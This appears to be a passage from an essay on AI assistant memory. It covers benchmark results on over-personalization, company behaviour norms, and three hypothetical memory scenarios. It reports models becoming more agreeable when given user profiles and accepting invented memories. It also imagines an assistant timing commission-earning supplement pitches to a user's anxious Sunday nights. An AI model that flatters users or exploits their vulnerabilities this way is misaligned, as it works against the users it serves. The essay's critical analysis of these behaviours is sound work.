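| GPT-4o mini | 83.1 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 41.9 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 52.1 | 37.1 | 33.9 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.9 | 47.7 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 35.0 |

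Across all the tests, memory lowered the score by 26.2% to 61.1%. The memory systems retrieved entries even for unrelated questions, and the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

The drop looks worse than it is. A model without memories can't bring them into an answer, so it scores nearly perfectly on irrelevance by default. More than half of the questions test for repetition, but someone with a restricted diet may want similar answers every time. The models are also old. Even so, the differences between memory systems show that a richer profile of the user tends to make the problem worse.

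Users may not learn much by asking an assistant what it remembers. Jarin and colleagues found that an assistant's denial that it knows a fact proves little, and its claim to remember something may be no better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26.4 out of 100 for resisting invented memories even when it had no memory at all, so it often went along with things that had never happened.

Hu and colleagues also tried five ways of filtering or compressing the memories before the model used them. The most effective improved the over-personalization score by up to 20% but reduced performance on a separate test of useful recall by up to 8.5%. Gentler methods preserved recall but improved the score by at most 6.7%. PersistBench found the same trade-off, which suggests that companies can't yet remove these errors without giving up some of the benefit users want.

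### What AI companies tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and much of this guidance applies whether or not a user knows about memory. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude allows it to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. The constitution treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset the person if she found out, as a warning sign of manipulation. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not make it work against its users' basic interests.

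The company's usual defence depends on whether the user knew. The constitution's warning sign depends on how she would react if she knew everything, so it applies even if she never finds out. She would probably accept a recommendation to work from home because of her illness, but she would object to a sales pitch timed for her most anxious evening.

Claude's constitution accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution is less precise about privacy, which it treats as one of many values for the model to weigh.

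The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant not to steer users towards its own agenda and rule out OpenAI's revenue as a goal for the model. They discourage flattery, unprompted comments about a user's personal characteristics or situation, and behaviour that could isolate people or deepen their emotional reliance. The privacy section deals mainly with requests for sensitive information about other people, so it covers at least some people who have not consented.

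Written norms are only a start. When Jain and colleagues gave models from both companies a profile of the user, the models became more agreeable, which is close to the behavior they are supposed to avoid under these documents. Users also can't check whether a particular answer followed the norms, and each company can rewrite its own document. The norms would bind companies more strongly if regulators treated them as promises, as the Federal Trade Commission has treated privacy notices.

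### Three memories of the same woman

Suppose the woman tells her assistant to remember that she likes short emails. She knows about the entry because she asked for it, she can foresee nearly everything it will do, and a mistake would waste a few seconds of her time. Her awareness is almost enough to make this memory legitimate. The company still has to delete the entry if she changes her mind, and the assistant should write a long email when she asks for one.

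Suppose an assistant saves by default the fact that a user has bowel disease. If she has never heard of the memory feature, she has not permitted this. If she has read the help page and done nothing about it, she understands part of what may happen, but she has neither given explicit consent under the GDPR nor authorised anything in Faden and Beauchamp's sense. If the assistant asks, when she first mentions the illness, whether to remember it for advice about food and work, and she says yes, she has permitted that use and it would be paternalistic to overrule her.

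Her awareness was necessary for that answer, but the answer covers only food and work. It doesn't permit the message to the landlord, and it no longer applies once she deletes the entry. The company has to enforce those limits itself by keeping separate memory stores, making sure deletion works, and having someone check both.

In the last version, the assistant builds an emotional profile from her evening conversations. It infers that her fear of losing her job is strongest on Sunday nights, and it recommends a supplement then, on which the company earns a commission. Even if the company told her all this in plain language and she kept using the assistant, her knowledge would do little to make the practice legitimate. The experiments on disclosed conflicts and targeted advertisements suggest that she would not discount the pitch enough, and she would have to resist it when the company had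 calculated she was least able to. The practice is disloyal by design, and it fails the test of whether one would be willing to disclose the influence while using it.

She can be free to buy supplements without the company exploiting her fear to sell them. A defender could reply that advertisers have always played on people's fears. The practice may even be legal, because one overpriced bottle is probably not the significant harm required for a ban under the AI Act, though the harm could become significant if she spent heavily or stopped taking her medicine. The company could instead recommend products only when she asks, choose them for her diet and keep the commission out of the ranking. She could then judge the advice on its merits, and telling her about the commission would be useful again.
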